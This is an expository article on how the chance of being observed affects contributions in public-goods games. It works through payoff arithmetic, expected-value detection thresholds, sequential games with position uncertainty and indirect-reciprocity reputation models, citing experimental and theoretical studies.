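# How the chance of being observed affects cooperation in public-goods games

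## The public-goods game and what it means to be observed

A public-goods game is an experiment or mathematical model in which several players each decide how much of their own money to put into a shared pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot by a fixed factor and divides the result equally among all the players, regardless of how much each put in. Economists, psychologists and biologists use the game as a simple model of goods like street lighting or clean air, which people can enjoy without paying for them. A player who keeps their money and takes a share of the pot anyway is free-riding.

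A free-rider whom nobody can identify keeps the whole gain, but one whom others recognise may lose their good opinion or future help. In most real cases, people can't be sure whether anyone is watching and have to guess. The problem is to work out when contributing is the best choice for an agent who knows or can estimate the chance of being seen, and to find out whether people behave that way.

### The payoffs

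*Public Goods*, Ledyard's (1993) survey of the early experiments, describes a simple design. Four undergraduates sit at a table with $5 each. Without talking, each puts some amount between $0 and $5 into an envelope. The experimenter adds up the money, doubles it and splits it four ways. If everyone gives $5, everyone goes home with $10. But each dollar a student gives returns only 50 cents to that student, so each of the four earns more by giving nothing.

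The general version has N players, each with the same endowment e. Player i contributes c_i, and the experimenter multiplies the total by M. Player i then receives

payoff_i = e − c_i + ρ × (c_1 + c_2 + … + c_N), where ρ = M/N.

The marginal return ρ is what a player gets back from each dollar they contribute. Alsobay, Rand and colleagues (2025) define it the same way in *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games*, under its usual name, "marginal per capita return". The game is a dilemma when ρ is below 1, so that a contributed dollar returns less than a dollar to its giver, and Nρ is above 1, so that it returns more than a dollar to the group (Andreoni and Croson 2008, *Partners versus Strangers*).

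In a game with four players who have $10 each and a pot that is multiplied by 1.6, ρ = 1.6/4 = 0.4. These values are ordinary; CORE Econ's *Public goods game*, a classroom version, has the same group size and multiplier. The table gives one player's earnings, assuming that everybody contributes either all $10 or nothing.

| | No one else contributes | One other does | Two others do | All three others do |
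|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player contributes $10 | $4 | $8 | $12 | $16 |
| Player free-rides | $10 | $14 | $18 | $22 |

If all four players contribute their $10, the pot grows from $40 to $64 and pays each player $16. A lone free-rider keeps $10 and collects 0.4 × $30 = $12 from the pot, for a total of $22. If nobody contributes, everyone keeps their $10.

In every column the free-rider is $6 better off. The player's share of what the others put in is the same in both rows, so it cancels, leaving a difference of (1 − ρ) × $10. Game theorists call free-riding the dominant choice here because it pays best whatever the others do.

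A lone free-rider finishes $10 ahead of the others in the group, with $22 to their $12 each. But the free-rider gains only $6 by free-riding, because contributing would have raised their own share of the pot by $4. The other three lose $4 each, $12 in all, so the group as a whole is $6 poorer.

Dominance holds for a player who cares only about the money and whose choice affects nothing that happens afterwards. An observer can upset either condition, by responding later to what they saw or simply because the player minds what they think. (People also contribute with neither reason in play. In a game that they knew they would play only once, with four players and ρ = 0.4, the Zurich students studied by Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001), in *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, put in about a third of their tokens.)

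### Playing once and playing again

A one-shot game is never repeated with the same players. Fischbacher and colleagues chose this design so that no one could contribute to earn goodwill for later rounds. In a repeated game, future rounds can affect what players contribute, but how much they matter depends on how the game ends.

If everyone knows the number of rounds, free-riding is dominant in the last round, just as in a single game, because there are no later rounds to influence. Everyone can foresee this, so contributing in the second-to-last round brings no later benefit either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Andreoni (1988), in *Why Free Ride?*, gives zero contributions in every round as the only equilibrium of a game of known length. The argument requires every player to be sure that the others reason the same way. A player who suspects that some partners are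 less calculating may do better by contributing early to maintain their goodwill, then free-riding near the end.

A random ending changes the result more thoroughly. In *Cooperation in public goods experiments with random and finite stopping rules*, Anderson, Hicks and Turscak (2024) threw a die after each round and stopped the game on a six, so each round had a 5/6 chance of being followed by another. Suppose all players contribute until someone free-rides, after which nobody contributes again. In the example of four players with $10, a free-rider gains $6 now ($22 instead of $16) and loses $6 in every later round ($10 instead of $16). A player can expect five more rounds, so the expected loss is $30. Free-riding would break even only if the chance of another round fell to one half. Universal free-riding is also an equilibrium, so the random ending makes full contribution possible but doesn't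 guarantee it.

The results of that experiment partly fit the theory. In the first few rounds, groups of four with a random ending and groups with a known ending contributed about the same, around half of their five tokens. Late in the game, contributions in the 11-round version fell to roughly half a token, while the random-ending groups still playing stayed near their starting level. Similarly, in two-person prisoner's dilemmas, where each player either cooperates or defects, cooperation rises with the chance of another round, according to the review *Statistical physics of human cooperation* (2017).

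Keeping a group together does not reliably raise contributions. Andreoni compared 30 "Partners", who stayed in the same group of five for ten rounds, with 40 "Strangers", whom a computer reshuffled after every round. Partners gave less, an average of 16.6 tokens out of 50 against 20.7 for Strangers, the opposite of what we would expect if people contributed to build up goodwill. Among later studies, Andreoni and Croson count five in which Partners gave more, four in which Strangers did and four with no difference. One possible reason for the original result is that Andreoni's players learned only their group's total, so a Partner who gave generously could not earn personal credit for it.

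### Four things that "observed" can mean

Experimenters have varied what players learn about each other in several ways, and the word "observed" covers at least four situations.

In the most private version of the game, people learn only the group total. If the pot in the example holds $30, each contributor knows that $10 is missing. If the game allows only all-or-nothing contributions, each contributor also knows that exactly one of the other three free-rode, but without further clues all three are equally suspect. If players can give any amount, even the number of culprits is unclear, since two people who gave $7 and one who gave $6 leave the same gap as one person who gave nothing. Border points out in *Moral hazard in teams*, lecture notes on the economics of joint work, that when only the team's output is visible, nobody knows who shirked, so a penalty has to fall on everyone. The threat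 of never contributing again is such a penalty, because it depends only on the total and hurts the innocent as much as the guilty.

The total reveals what each player contributed if the pot is empty or full. In a group of two, any total does this, because each player can subtract their own contribution to find the other's. This is a good reason for care in generalizing from two-person games, on which much of the theory rests, since the total usually hides individual contributions in larger groups.

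Players may also learn each individual amount without learning whose it was. They can then see that someone gave nothing and how common free-riding is, but they cannot hold anyone to account outside the game. Croson (2001), in *Feedback in voluntary contribution mechanisms*, found the same average contribution whether people saw individual amounts or only the total, though groups that saw individual amounts differed more from one another. Pooling 71 studies in which groups stayed together, Fiala and Suetens (2017), in *Transparency and cooperation in repeated dilemma games*, estimate that feedback on each member's choice raises contributions by about six percentage points of the endowment, after allowing for differences in ρ. Feedback on each member's earnings lowers contributions by about twelve points. In a linear game anyone can work out contributions from earnings, but a list of earnings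 draws attention to whoever earned the most, and players may copy them. The study does not separate feedback with names from feedback without, so it provides little evidence about the effect of being identified.

Players are identified when others can see how much each of them gave. Andreoni and Petrie (2004), in *Public goods experiments without confidentiality*, compared four conditions, only the last of which identified players in this way. In the baseline, groups of five learned only the total. A second set of groups also saw every amount, listed from highest to lowest without showing who gave it. A third saw photographs of their fellow members but no individual amounts, and a fourth saw each person's amount under that person's photograph. Croson and Marks, in *Identifiability of Individual Contributions in a Threshold Public Goods Experiment*, made nearly the same comparison, between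 groups that saw the total, anonymous amounts or amounts linked to contributors. They used a threshold game, in which the project goes ahead only if contributions reach a set sum, so the incentives differ from those of the linear game. Anonymity can also be partial. In *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (2025), the "anonymous" players were largely indistinguishable on screen, which made it hard, though perhaps not impossible, to keep track of who was doing the work.

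Finally, people outside the group may find out. In a one-shot game, most of the material consequences come from these outsiders, because the group's members have no later rounds in which to repay one another. An outsider who has heard about the free-riding can still refuse to help, hire or trust the person. *Indirect reciprocity in the public goods game with collective reputations* (2023) models observation by outsiders. Members of a large population form groups and play, each person outside a group has a fixed probability of observing its game, and those observations affect the players' reputations.

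The chance of being observed, q, is the probability that people who can respond to a player's choice learn both the choice and who made it. If players see only a list of amounts without names, q is zero. The same is true if they see only the group total, apart from the exceptions above. Showing a player's photograph and amount to strangers who will never meet the player again may also leave q at zero, since the strangers cannot respond. Such an audience can still make a person feel proud or ashamed, and Andreoni and Petrie discuss both feelings as possible reasons for giving.

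### Several weak observers

A player may face many people, none of whom is likely to notice anything. Their small chances add up faster than intuition suggests. If each of n people notices with probability p, independently of the rest, the chance that all of them miss it is (1 − p)^n, and so

chance that at least one notices = 1 − (1 − p)^n.

If ten people each have an independent 5% chance of being observed, the chance that at least one of them is observed is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. With fourteen people, it is just over one half. The same calculation gives the chance that a person who free-rides on ten separate occasions, with a 5% chance of discovery each time, is discovered at least once.

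The combined chance depends heavily on whether the ten people find out independently. If they would all learn of the free-riding from one shared source, such as a leaked list of donors, then either all find out or none does, and the chance stays at 5%. Real observers usually fall between these cases. The combined chance also depends on whether a person who notices can identify the free-rider. If only half of those who notice can, each person's chance drops to 2.5% and the combined chance to about 22%.

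The 40% chance of at least one witness is the right measure if witnesses spread the news, because one is then enough to inform everybody. If each witness keeps quiet and only withdraws their own help, the player should care about the expected number of witnesses, which is 10 × 0.05 = 0.5.

### Five positions

There are five main positions on how players should, or do, respond to the chance of being observed. On the expected-value view, a player should contribute when that chance, multiplied by the future benefits that a seen free-rider would lose, exceeds the cost of contributing ($6 in the example). Theorists of reputation ask how third parties treat people of good and bad standing, and whether people who behave well only in public do better than those who also behave well in private. Others argue that contributing can be the better choice even when one is probably unseen, because wrongly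 thinking oneself unseen can lead to much larger losses than wrongly thinking oneself watched. A fourth group points out that people's intentions are partly visible, so others may detect a plan to free-ride before making their own choice and free-ride in response. The last position is that people value their social image for its own sake, and so act differently even in front of an audience that cannot reward or punish them.

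These positions differ on three questions. The first is whether being seen raises contributions and, if so, whether reputation is the reason. Expected value, reputation and social image all predict a rise, so a rise alone cannot show which is right. The second is whether the size of the chance matters. A player who follows the expected-value rule contributes nothing below a certain chance of being seen and everything above it, whereas someone guarding against a costly mistake may contribute even when the chance is well below the threshold they would name if asked. The third is why people contribute when nobody can see them, since the expected-value rule by itself implies they never should.

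## Expected value: contribute when the likely loss from being seen exceeds the cost

The expected-value rule is meant for a player who cares only about money. Contributing always costs money, while free-riding only risks a loss, so the player weights that loss by its probability. A player who knows the chance of being seen will end up with less money on average by following any other rule.

### The threshold chance

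Let V be the player's foregone benefits, the future gains they lose if others see them free-ride instead of contribute. For a player with an endowment of 1, contributing everything costs 1 − ρ, because ρ comes back from the pot. Free-riding saves that amount for certain and loses V with probability q. Contributing therefore has the higher expected value when

qV > 1 − ρ, or equivalently when q > q*, where q* = (1 − ρ)/V.

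In the example of four players with $10 each and ρ = 0.4, contributing costs $6. Suppose a free-rider whom others identify loses V = $24 worth of later help and joint projects. The threshold chance q* is then 6/24, or 25%. If the chance of being seen is 20%, free-riding has an expected loss of $4.80, so the player should keep the $10. At 30%, the expected loss is $7.20, so the player should contribute. If V were below $6, the player should keep the $10 even if certain to be seen.

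What the others are putting in now doesn't matter, but the player does have to guess how they will react afterwards.

### The parallel with fines and audits

Economists reason about crime in the same way. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, assumes that a person commits an offence if its expected utility is higher than that of other uses of their time. Stigler (1974), in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, calculates that a $1,000 fine with a one-in-ten chance of conviction is an expected punishment of $100. For a free-rider, q corresponds to the chance of an audit and V to the fine. A 5% chance of losing $120 deters as much as a 50% chance of losing $12, because the expected loss is $6 in both cases.

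Becker shows that this exact trade-off holds only for people who are neutral about risk. A risk-averse person responds more to a percentage increase in the fine than to the same increase in the chance of conviction, and a person who enjoys risk does the reverse. Risk aversion lowers the threshold for contributing. In the example, a player who has $100 and logarithmic utility (a standard way to represent mild risk aversion) would contribute once the chance of being seen reached about 23%, instead of 25%.

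Stigler also warns about very heavy penalties, since a thief who would lose a hand for taking $5 might as well take $5,000. Likewise, if a group cuts off anyone who gives less than the full $10, a player who holds back $1 risks as much as one who holds back everything, so nobody has a reason to hold back only a little. The best choice is also all or nothing if the loss grows in proportion to the shortfall. Partial contributions make sense when others overlook small shortfalls and react much more strongly to large ones. For example, if the loss rises with the square of the shortfall and reaches $24 for giving nothing, a player with a 25% chance of being seen does best to give $5.

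### Calculating the loss from repeated play

We assumed that V was $24, but in a repeated game we can calculate it. Suppose again that free-riding ends all contributions for good, but now only if the group detects it. After each round, the game continues with probability δ.

Each round without cooperation costs a player $6, or ρN − 1 for an endowment of 1. The expected number of later rounds is δ + δ² + δ³ + …, which equals δ/(1 − δ). So

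V = δ(ρN − 1)/(1 − δ),

and substituting this into the formula for the threshold gives

q* = (1 − ρ)(1 − δ) / (δ(ρN − 1)).

With δ = 0.9, a player can expect nine more rounds, so the loss is 9 × $6 = $54 and q* is 6/54, or about 11%.

Dasdan (2025), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, gives a computer-checked proof of a general version of this condition. In the model, players cooperate until a public alarm goes off, then defect for good. The alarm goes off with a fixed probability if one player defects and never goes off if all cooperate. Full cooperation in every round is an equilibrium exactly when the gain from defecting is no greater than the chance of an alarm times the later loss. Dasdan also proves that if this condition fails, no other response to the alarm could keep everyone cooperating permanently, provided that the others can't push a defector below what the defector would earn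 if everybody defected. They can't in a public-goods game, because a free-rider always keeps at least their endowment. So if stopping contributions is the only punishment, 11% is the lowest chance of detection at which self-interested players could sustain full contribution in the example.

This punishment falls on everyone, so the alarm doesn't need to identify the free-rider. In a laboratory game where the group learns its total after every round, any shortfall from full contribution raises the alarm, so detection is certain. The threshold matters when the total is hard to see. Wolitzky (2012), in *Cooperation with Network Monitoring*, gives the example of a village school to which some households give money, some give labour and others volunteer. Nobody sees all the contributions, and the school's quality may not become clear until its pupils' results are known years later.

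### How the threshold moves

The table changes one feature of the example at a time, starting from N = 4, ρ = 0.4 and δ = 0.9.

| Change | Threshold chance q* |
|---|---|
| None | 11% |
| δ = 0.5 | 100% |
| δ = 0.75 | 33% |
| δ = 0.99 | 1% |
| ρ = 0.3 | 39% |
| ρ = 0.5 | 6% |
| N = 3, same ρ | 33% |
| N = 10, same ρ | 2% |
| N = 2, same multiplier of 1.6 (ρ = 0.8) | 4% |
| N = 10, same multiplier of 1.6 (ρ = 0.16) | 16% |

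A longer expected future increases V and so lowers the threshold. A higher marginal return ρ also lowers it, both by reducing the net cost of contributing and by increasing the value of the cooperation a player could lose.

A larger group can raise or lower the threshold. If ρ stays the same as the group grows, each new member adds to what everyone else receives, so a free-rider has more to lose. Street lighting is roughly like this, since extra neighbours don't make a lamp dimmer. If the multiplier stays the same, each member gets back less of each dollar they contribute, so contributing costs more while full cooperation is worth no more than before. Wolitzky finds the same contrast in a more general model, where cooperation is typically greater in large groups for goods that everyone can enjoy in full and in small groups for goods that members have to divide. Pecorino (1999), in *The effect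 of group size on public good provision*, holds the level of provision fixed and finds that the patience needed for cooperation falls towards zero as the group grows.

These results depend on people in large groups still noticing free-riders. Bendor and Mookherjee (1987), in *Institutional Structure and the Logic of Ongoing Collective Action*, find that conditional cooperation can solve the problem if everyone monitors perfectly, but that it quickly loses value once monitoring becomes uncertain. Wang and Zudenkova (2014) study groups whose members are sometimes temporarily unable to contribute. In their model, adding members strengthens the incentive to cooperate in fairly small groups and weakens it in large ones.

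The probability q also leaves out how quickly the group learns of a lapse. In Wolitzky's model, each player either sees another's action perfectly or doesn't see it at all. People who see free-riding stop contributing, and others may then see that. When members are equally well monitored, the level of cooperation depends on how many people are expected to have learned of a lapse after one round, two rounds and so on, with later rounds counting for less. In the four-player example, if the group takes two extra rounds to react to a single lapse, the expected loss falls from $54 to about $44 and the threshold rises from 11% to about 14%.

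### Players who do not know their place in line

*Cooperation in Social Dilemmas through Position Uncertainty* (Gallice and Monzón, 2019) shows that self-interested players may contribute even in a one-shot game if they choose in sequence without knowing their position. Each player sees how many of the m players just before them contributed, but not which ones, and then contributes either everything or nothing. If everyone contributes unless they see a free-rider, anyone who free-rides causes all later players to do the same.

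Four players have $10 each, the experimenter multiplies the pot by 3, and each player sees the choices of up to two players immediately before them (m = 2). A player who sees two contributors must be third or fourth. If they contribute, everyone ends up contributing and they earn $30. If they free-ride, they earn $25 as the third player, because the fourth will copy them, and $32.50 as the fourth. The average of $28.75 is less than $30, so they contribute. If players knew their positions, the fourth would free-ride, the third would foresee this and free-ride too, and so on back to the first.

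In general, a player who has seen m contributors is equally likely to be anywhere from position m + 1 to position N. On average, (N + m − 1)/2 others have already contributed. Contributing is at least as good as free-riding if M − 1 ≥ (M/N)(N + m − 1)/2, where M is the multiplier, and this simplifies to

M ≥ 2(1 + (m − 1)/(N − m + 1)).

If each player sees only one predecessor, M must be at least 2. Gallice and Monzón prove that nobody contributes in equilibrium when M is below the bound. The multiplier of 1.6 in the earlier example is too low because a player who has seen one contributor expects two earlier contributions in total, and would earn $18 by free-riding but $16 by contributing.

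Later players in this game see how many people contributed but not who, so q is zero by the strict definition. The relevant probability is the chance that another player comes next and copies what they see. With a multiplier of 3, that chance is one half for a player who has seen two contributors.

The threat to copy a free-rider also has to be believable. When m is 2 or more, the next player will still see a free-rider even if the current player contributes, so free-riding is the best response. When m = 1, a player who sees a free-rider could restart the chain by contributing, and with a high multiplier it would pay to do so. Players then have less to fear from free-riding. Gallice and Monzón find an equilibrium for this case in which players who see a free-rider still contribute with some probability, low enough that the threat deters free-riding.

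Contributing is harder to sustain when players have partial knowledge of their place, but still possible. In the game with four players and m = 2, the multiplier must be at least 2.67 if players can only infer their place from the choices they see. If each player also receives a signal that is right half the time, the multiplier must be at least 3.2, and if the signal is right 90% of the time, it must be at least 3.86.

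*Efficient Public Good Provision Between and Within Groups* (2024) extends the idea to groups that move one after another, with the members of each group choosing simultaneously. Players in later groups stop contributing if they see that even one person in an earlier group failed to contribute, so each member's choice affects whether later groups contribute. The multiplier must be at least 2N/(N − n(m + 1) + 2), where n is the size of each group and m is now the number of earlier groups that players see. With twelve players and m = 1, it must be at least 2 if they move singly, 2.4 in pairs and 4 in groups of four. Larger groups need a higher multiplier because a free-rider also benefits from teammates who contribute at the same time. Two groups of six would need a multiplier of 12, which would make contributing free. The paper proposes that fundraisers contact small groups of donors in turn,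 without letting any group know that it is the last.

### Will the others respond?

All these thresholds assume that the other players react as the models require. In the repeated game, once the others have stopped contributing, each player has an incentive to stop too, because it saves $6 a round. But all the players would be better off if they resumed contributing, since each would earn $16 a round instead of $10. A player who expects the group to resume soon has less to lose from being seen. If the group stops contributing for only three rounds, V falls from $54 to about $15 and the threshold rises to 41%.

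Cooperation may also collapse only partly. If two of the other three stop contributing to a known free-rider's pot and the third carries on, the free-rider earns $14 a round, only $2 less than before, and the threshold is 33%. If only one of them stops, the free-rider earns $18 a round, more than if everyone cooperated. Being seen then costs nothing, so contributing doesn't pay at any value of q.

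In *Position Uncertainty in a Sequential Public Goods Game*, Anwar and Georgalos (2023) tested the game with four players and a multiplier of 3. Over ten rounds with newly mixed groups, 96 participants, mostly students, said what they would do after each possible record of earlier choices. Players who could see two predecessors' choices contributed an average of 6.8 of their ten tokens when they didn't know their place in the sequence and 5.8 when they did, which supports the theory. But only about a quarter behaved as the equilibrium requires. Most of the rest either contributed regardless of earlier choices or contributed if somebody before them had.

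That tolerance weakens the incentive to contribute. Players who did not know their place contributed 82% of the time after seeing two contributors and 78% after seeing only one. When they could see just one predecessor, they contributed 82% of the time if that person had contributed and 54% if not. If all later players respond at these last two rates, a player who has seen one contributor, and could be second, third or fourth, gains about 1.6 tokens on average by encouraging others to contribute. Contributing costs 2.5 tokens, so the player loses on average. The 54% is very close to the 53% that Gallice and Monzón's forgiving equilibrium predicts for this game, but in that equilibrium players always contribute after seeing a contribution. Here they did not do so 18% of the time, which is enough to make contributing unprofitable.

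A defender of the expected-value rule can accept all of this. Under the rule, players base their decision on the reactions they expect, and a self-interested player who expects mild reactions should free-ride. Grim threats are a convenient way to calculate V, but the rule doesn't depend on them. The defender can also point out that many people outside the group may respond, though explaining why they would requires a theory of reputation.

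### Mistakes about the chance

Players rarely know q. If they are unsure of it, the rule still works, because the expected loss depends only on the average. Someone who thinks q is equally likely to be 5% or 45% should act as if it were 25%. Misjudging that average is a more serious problem. If V is $54 and q is 50%, a player who doesn't contribute because they wrongly believe nobody is watching saves $6 and loses an expected $27. A player who contributes when nobody is watching wastes only $6. A defender of the rule would answer that players who know they tend to underestimate q should correct the estimate, not abandon the rule. The error-cost theory addresses whether people have evolved to lean towards caution because underestimating q can lose them more than overestimating it.

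The chance of being seen may also change with the player's own behaviour. Stigler notes that the police learn an offender's habits, so the probability of detection rises after each arrest. Similarly, a player who estimates q after failing to contribute once without being seen may underestimate the risk of being seen the tenth time.

Real groups sometimes blame people who contributed, whereas Dasdan's alarm never goes off by accident. With V fixed at $24 and a 5% chance that a contributor is wrongly accused, contributing reduces the risk of blame only to 5%, so the threshold rises from 25% to 30%. The effect is larger in the repeated game, because false alarms also shorten the cooperation that a free-rider risks losing. With δ = 0.9 and a 5% rate of false alarms, q* nearly doubles, from 11% to 21%.

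### Free-riding below the threshold

With V at $24, a player should contribute all $10 if the chance of being seen is 26% and nothing if it is 24%. A player certain of not being seen should always free-ride. This rule does not fully describe how people behave, as the Zurich students' contributions in a one-shot game showed. It may also seem too short-sighted as advice, because someone who free-rides whenever the odds favor it will probably be caught eventually.

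The risk of eventually being caught does not by itself make contributing worthwhile. In the repeated game with δ = 0.9 and a 5% chance of detection per round, a player who free-rides until caught has about a one-in-three chance of being caught before the game ends, but still expects to earn about $183 over the whole game, compared with $160 for a player who always contributes. The condition q < q* already accounts for the risk from future lapses.

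The defender has a better reply if the player's relationships are connected. Suppose the player belongs to ten such groups, and being seen free-riding in any one would end cooperation in all ten. The loss is then $540 instead of $54, and the threshold falls to about 1%. A player with a 5% chance of being seen should contribute, although they would do better to free-ride if the groups did not share information. People whose acquaintances talk to one another would therefore rarely be below the threshold, but under the rule they should still free-ride whenever they are.

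Another reply is to count a player's concern for others as well as money. Each dollar contributed in the example costs its giver 60 cents and brings the other three players $1.20 in total. A player who values a dollar for someone else at 25 cents therefore faces a net cost of only 30 cents, which halves the threshold from 25% to 12.5%. At 50 cents, the net cost is zero and the player contributes even when q is zero. The arithmetic is correct, but private contributions then come from the player's concern for others, not from the chance of being seen.

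## Reputation: the same rule in public and in private, or a different one

The expected-value rule takes V, the loss from being seen free-riding, as given. In a one-shot game, V depends mostly on how outsiders treat the free-rider afterwards. They lose nothing directly by treating a free-rider like anyone else, so V is close to zero unless they have a reason to favour people with good reputations. Theorists of indirect reciprocity propose that people help those who have helped others because refusing would damage their own reputations. Most of this theory concerns one person deciding whether to help another, so applying it to public-goods games requires extra assumptions.

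### Helping strangers with a good name

Nowak and Sigmund (1998), in *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring / The Dynamics of Indirect Reciprocity*, model a large population whose members meet in random pairs. In each pair, one member, the donor, can pay a cost c to give the other a larger benefit b. The two will almost certainly never meet again, so the recipient can't return the favour. Donors earn a good score by helping and a bad one by refusing. Defectors never help. Discriminators help unless they know that their partner has a bad score, and they know a given partner's score with probability q.

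Discriminators can hold out against defectors only if

q > c/b.

A donor who refuses to help saves c. The next time they need help, the potential donor knows about the refusal with probability q and, if so, withholds b, so refusing loses them qb on average. Helping is therefore the better choice when q is greater than c/b. If help costs $6 and is worth $18 to the recipient, q has to be above one third. This is the same threshold as q* in the expected-value rule, with c as the cost of contributing and b as V.

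Players must also meet enough times, because everyone starts with a good score and a defector loses it only by refusing to help someone. The average number of rounds has to exceed (bq + c)/(bq − c). When the benefit of help, b, is three times its cost, c, this threshold is five rounds if q is 50% and eleven if q is 40%, and it grows without limit as q falls towards one third.

Players have a harder time knowing one another's scores in larger populations. In one set of simulations, helpers gave up a tenth of what recipients gained, about ten random onlookers saw each act, and each player kept their own scores of the others. Cooperative strategies made up an average of 90% of the population when it had 20 players, 47% when it had 50 and 18% when it had 100.

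The flaw in this way of scoring is that a discriminator who turns away a defector gets the same bad score as someone who refuses a generous person. When defectors are absent, players who help everybody do as well as discriminators, so their numbers can drift upwards until there are enough of them for defectors to exploit. Nowak and Sigmund's simulations go through endless cycles of this kind. Later models avoid the flaw by letting observers consider whom the donor refused.

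### The honest rule and the hypocritical rule

Ohtsuki, Iwasa and Nowak (2015), in *Reputation Effects in Public and Private Interactions*, study the same game when some meetings are public and others private. A share s of meetings are public, and everyone learns what the donor did. In a private meeting they learn it only with probability q, and otherwise the donor's reputation stays as it was. Everybody agrees on who has a good reputation. The overall visibility of a donor's act, averaged over all meetings, is

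s + (1 − s)q.

Players choose among 16 rules for when to help. Under the honest rule, they help people in good standing and refuse those in bad standing, both in public and in private. Under the hypocritical rule, they do the same in public but refuse everyone in private. The question is which rules are evolutionarily stable, meaning that once everyone follows the rule, no rare alternative can beat it.

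Suppose that everyone is honest, and a donor of good standing meets another such person in private. Helping costs c. Refusing costs nothing at first, but with probability q people learn of it and the donor falls into bad standing. Others then withhold help, worth b each round, until observers see the donor do a good deed. The chance of this in any round equals the overall visibility, so a bad name lasts 1/(overall visibility) rounds on average. Refusing therefore has an expected cost of qb/(overall visibility). Helping is the better choice when that exceeds c, so the honest rule is stable, given suitable social norms, if

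b/c > (s + (1 − s)q)/q.

A good name is worth less among hypocrites, because it brings help only in public. A person with a bad name loses sb per round instead of b. Refusing in public, where everyone sees it, costs sb/(overall visibility), so the hypocritical rule can be stable if

b/c > (s + (1 − s)q)/s.

If half of all meetings are public and private acts come to light 20% of the time, overall visibility is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6. The honest rule then needs a benefit-to-cost ratio (b/c) above 0.6/0.2 = 3, and the hypocritical rule needs one above 0.6/0.5 = 1.2. Suppose help costs $6 and is worth $20. Refusing in private costs an honest player an expected $20 × 0.2/0.6, or about $6.67, so the player does better to help. If help is worth only $15, the expected loss falls to $5, and the player does better to refuse in private. Hypocrites still help in public, because refusing would cost them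 $15 × 0.5/0.6 = $12.50.

The 1998 condition would require b/c above 1/0.2 = 5 for the same value of q. The thresholds differ because people lack different information in the two models. In the earlier model, a donor's score always changes, but the next partner may not know it, so someone with a bad score still gets help from partners who are unaware of it. In Ohtsuki and colleagues' model, everyone knows the current reputations, but an act may go unobserved. Someone with a bad reputation keeps it until somebody sees them help, so a lack of observers can also hurt defectors.

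The next table shows what the two rules require when q is 20% and the share of public meetings changes.

| Share of public meetings (s) | Overall visibility | Honest rule needs b/c above | Hypocritical rule needs b/c above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.28 | 1.4 | 2.8 |
| 50% | 0.60 | 3.0 | 1.2 |
| 90% | 0.92 | 4.6 | 1.02 |

Private help becomes harder to sustain as public meetings become more common, because a person who damages their reputation in private can quickly repair it in public. When nearly all meetings are public, the honest rule's requirement approaches 5, the figure from the 1998 condition. Ohtsuki and colleagues predict that people will refuse to help in private when private acts rarely become known and private meetings are also rare.

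Mixing public and private meetings can eliminate cooperation. If half of meetings are public and q is 50%, both rules need b/c above 1.5 to be stable. At b/c = 1.4, universal defection is the only stable outcome, even though people see three quarters of all acts. If all meetings were private and q were still 50%, the honest rule would be stable at any b/c above 1.

### How observers judge, and why honesty pays

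Stability also depends on the social norm, the shared standard by which observers judge a donor. Ohtsuki and colleagues check all 256 norms that take account of the donor's act, the recipient's standing and whether the meeting was public. Nine of them can make the honest rule stable, and 48 can make the hypocritical rule stable. Under all nine, helping a person of good standing is good and refusing them is bad, in private as well as in public. The nine differ on how donors should treat people of bad standing. Under stern judging, for example, donors should refuse such people and lose their good name if they help. Under shunning, a donor who meets such a person gets a bad name whether they help or refuse. Hypocrites refuse everyone in private, which may be why their rule is stable under more norms.

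Universal defection is stable under every norm, because a good reputation brings no benefit when nobody helps. The model can therefore explain how helping lasts, but not how it starts. Where both the honest and the hypocritical rule are stable, the conditions don't determine which one a population will adopt. When half of meetings are public, an honest population provides twice as much help as a hypocritical one. Ohtsuki and colleagues argue that competition between groups, or people moving to better-off groups, would probably favour the more cooperative rule.

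Ohtsuki and colleagues also give a cynical interpretation, in which honest players help in private because it benefits them on average, not because they have higher morals. The honest rule is stable only if private acts come to light often enough. Honest players therefore follow the expected-value rule, counting the loss from a bad reputation for as long as it lasts. As q, the chance that a private act is revealed, approaches zero, the benefit needed to justify private help grows without limit, so the theory gives no reason to help in a meeting that will certainly stay secret.

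The honest rule also relies on private meetings being similarly likely to become known. In an honest population, helping is worthwhile in any particular meeting if the chance of that act becoming known is above c/b times the overall visibility. If visibility is 0.6 and the benefit of help is four times its cost, the threshold is 15%. Suppose that half of private meetings have a 5% chance of becoming known and the other half 35%. The average, 20%, is still above the threshold, so a player who can't tell them apart should help in all of them. A player who can tell should refuse in the 5% half, unless they often misjudge which half they are in.

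### When the size of the chance matters

Kim and Murase (2025), in *Incomplete Reputation Information and Punishment in Indirect Reciprocity*, compare the two kinds of missing information, using the donation game with reputations on which everyone agrees. In their first model, observers miss some acts, and a missed act leaves the donor's reputation unchanged. The chance of being observed has no effect on whether cooperation is stable, because if observers see only one act in ten, a refusal is one-tenth as likely to ruin the donor's reputation, but the damage lasts ten times as long. This corresponds to Ohtsuki and colleagues' model with no public meetings, where the honest rule needs only b/c above 1.

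In the second model, players sometimes don't know a recipient's reputation, and they then treat the recipient as good. Cooperation then requires qb > c, the 1998 condition. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (2026) uses a similar assumption in simulations of agents that learn by trial and error. Each agent sees a partner's reputation with probability q and otherwise treats the partner as good.

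Whether a small chance of being observed undermines cooperation therefore depends on what people think of someone they haven't observed lately. Rare observation can be enough to sustain cooperation if people go on believing the last thing they heard, but not if they forget and trust those whose past they don't know. When public and private meetings mix, cooperation depends mainly on how visible an act is compared with the average act.

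The result for lasting reputations holds only if players stay in the game for a long time. Suppose that observers see 1% of acts and a player has 20 rounds left. A bad name would last 100 rounds on average in an endless game, but only about 18 in this one. The expected loss from refusing is then 0.01 × 18 × b, so b/c has to exceed about 5.5 instead of 1. Kim and Murase also point out that observers must agree. If people form separate opinions, they disagree more when fewer acts are observed. When only one person at a time learns of each act, opinions may become completely independent, and no norm can then keep a uniform population cooperating.

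The chance of discovery also matters in an earlier model that allows private opinions. In *Evolutionary stability and resistance to cheating in an indirect reciprocity model* (Martinez-Vaquero and Cuesta, 2013), each person judges donors separately, and some acts have no witnesses. Cheats refuse help with some probability, whatever the recipient's reputation. Whether an honest population can resist them depends on a condition much like the 1998 one, where the relevant probability is the chance of discovering the cheat.

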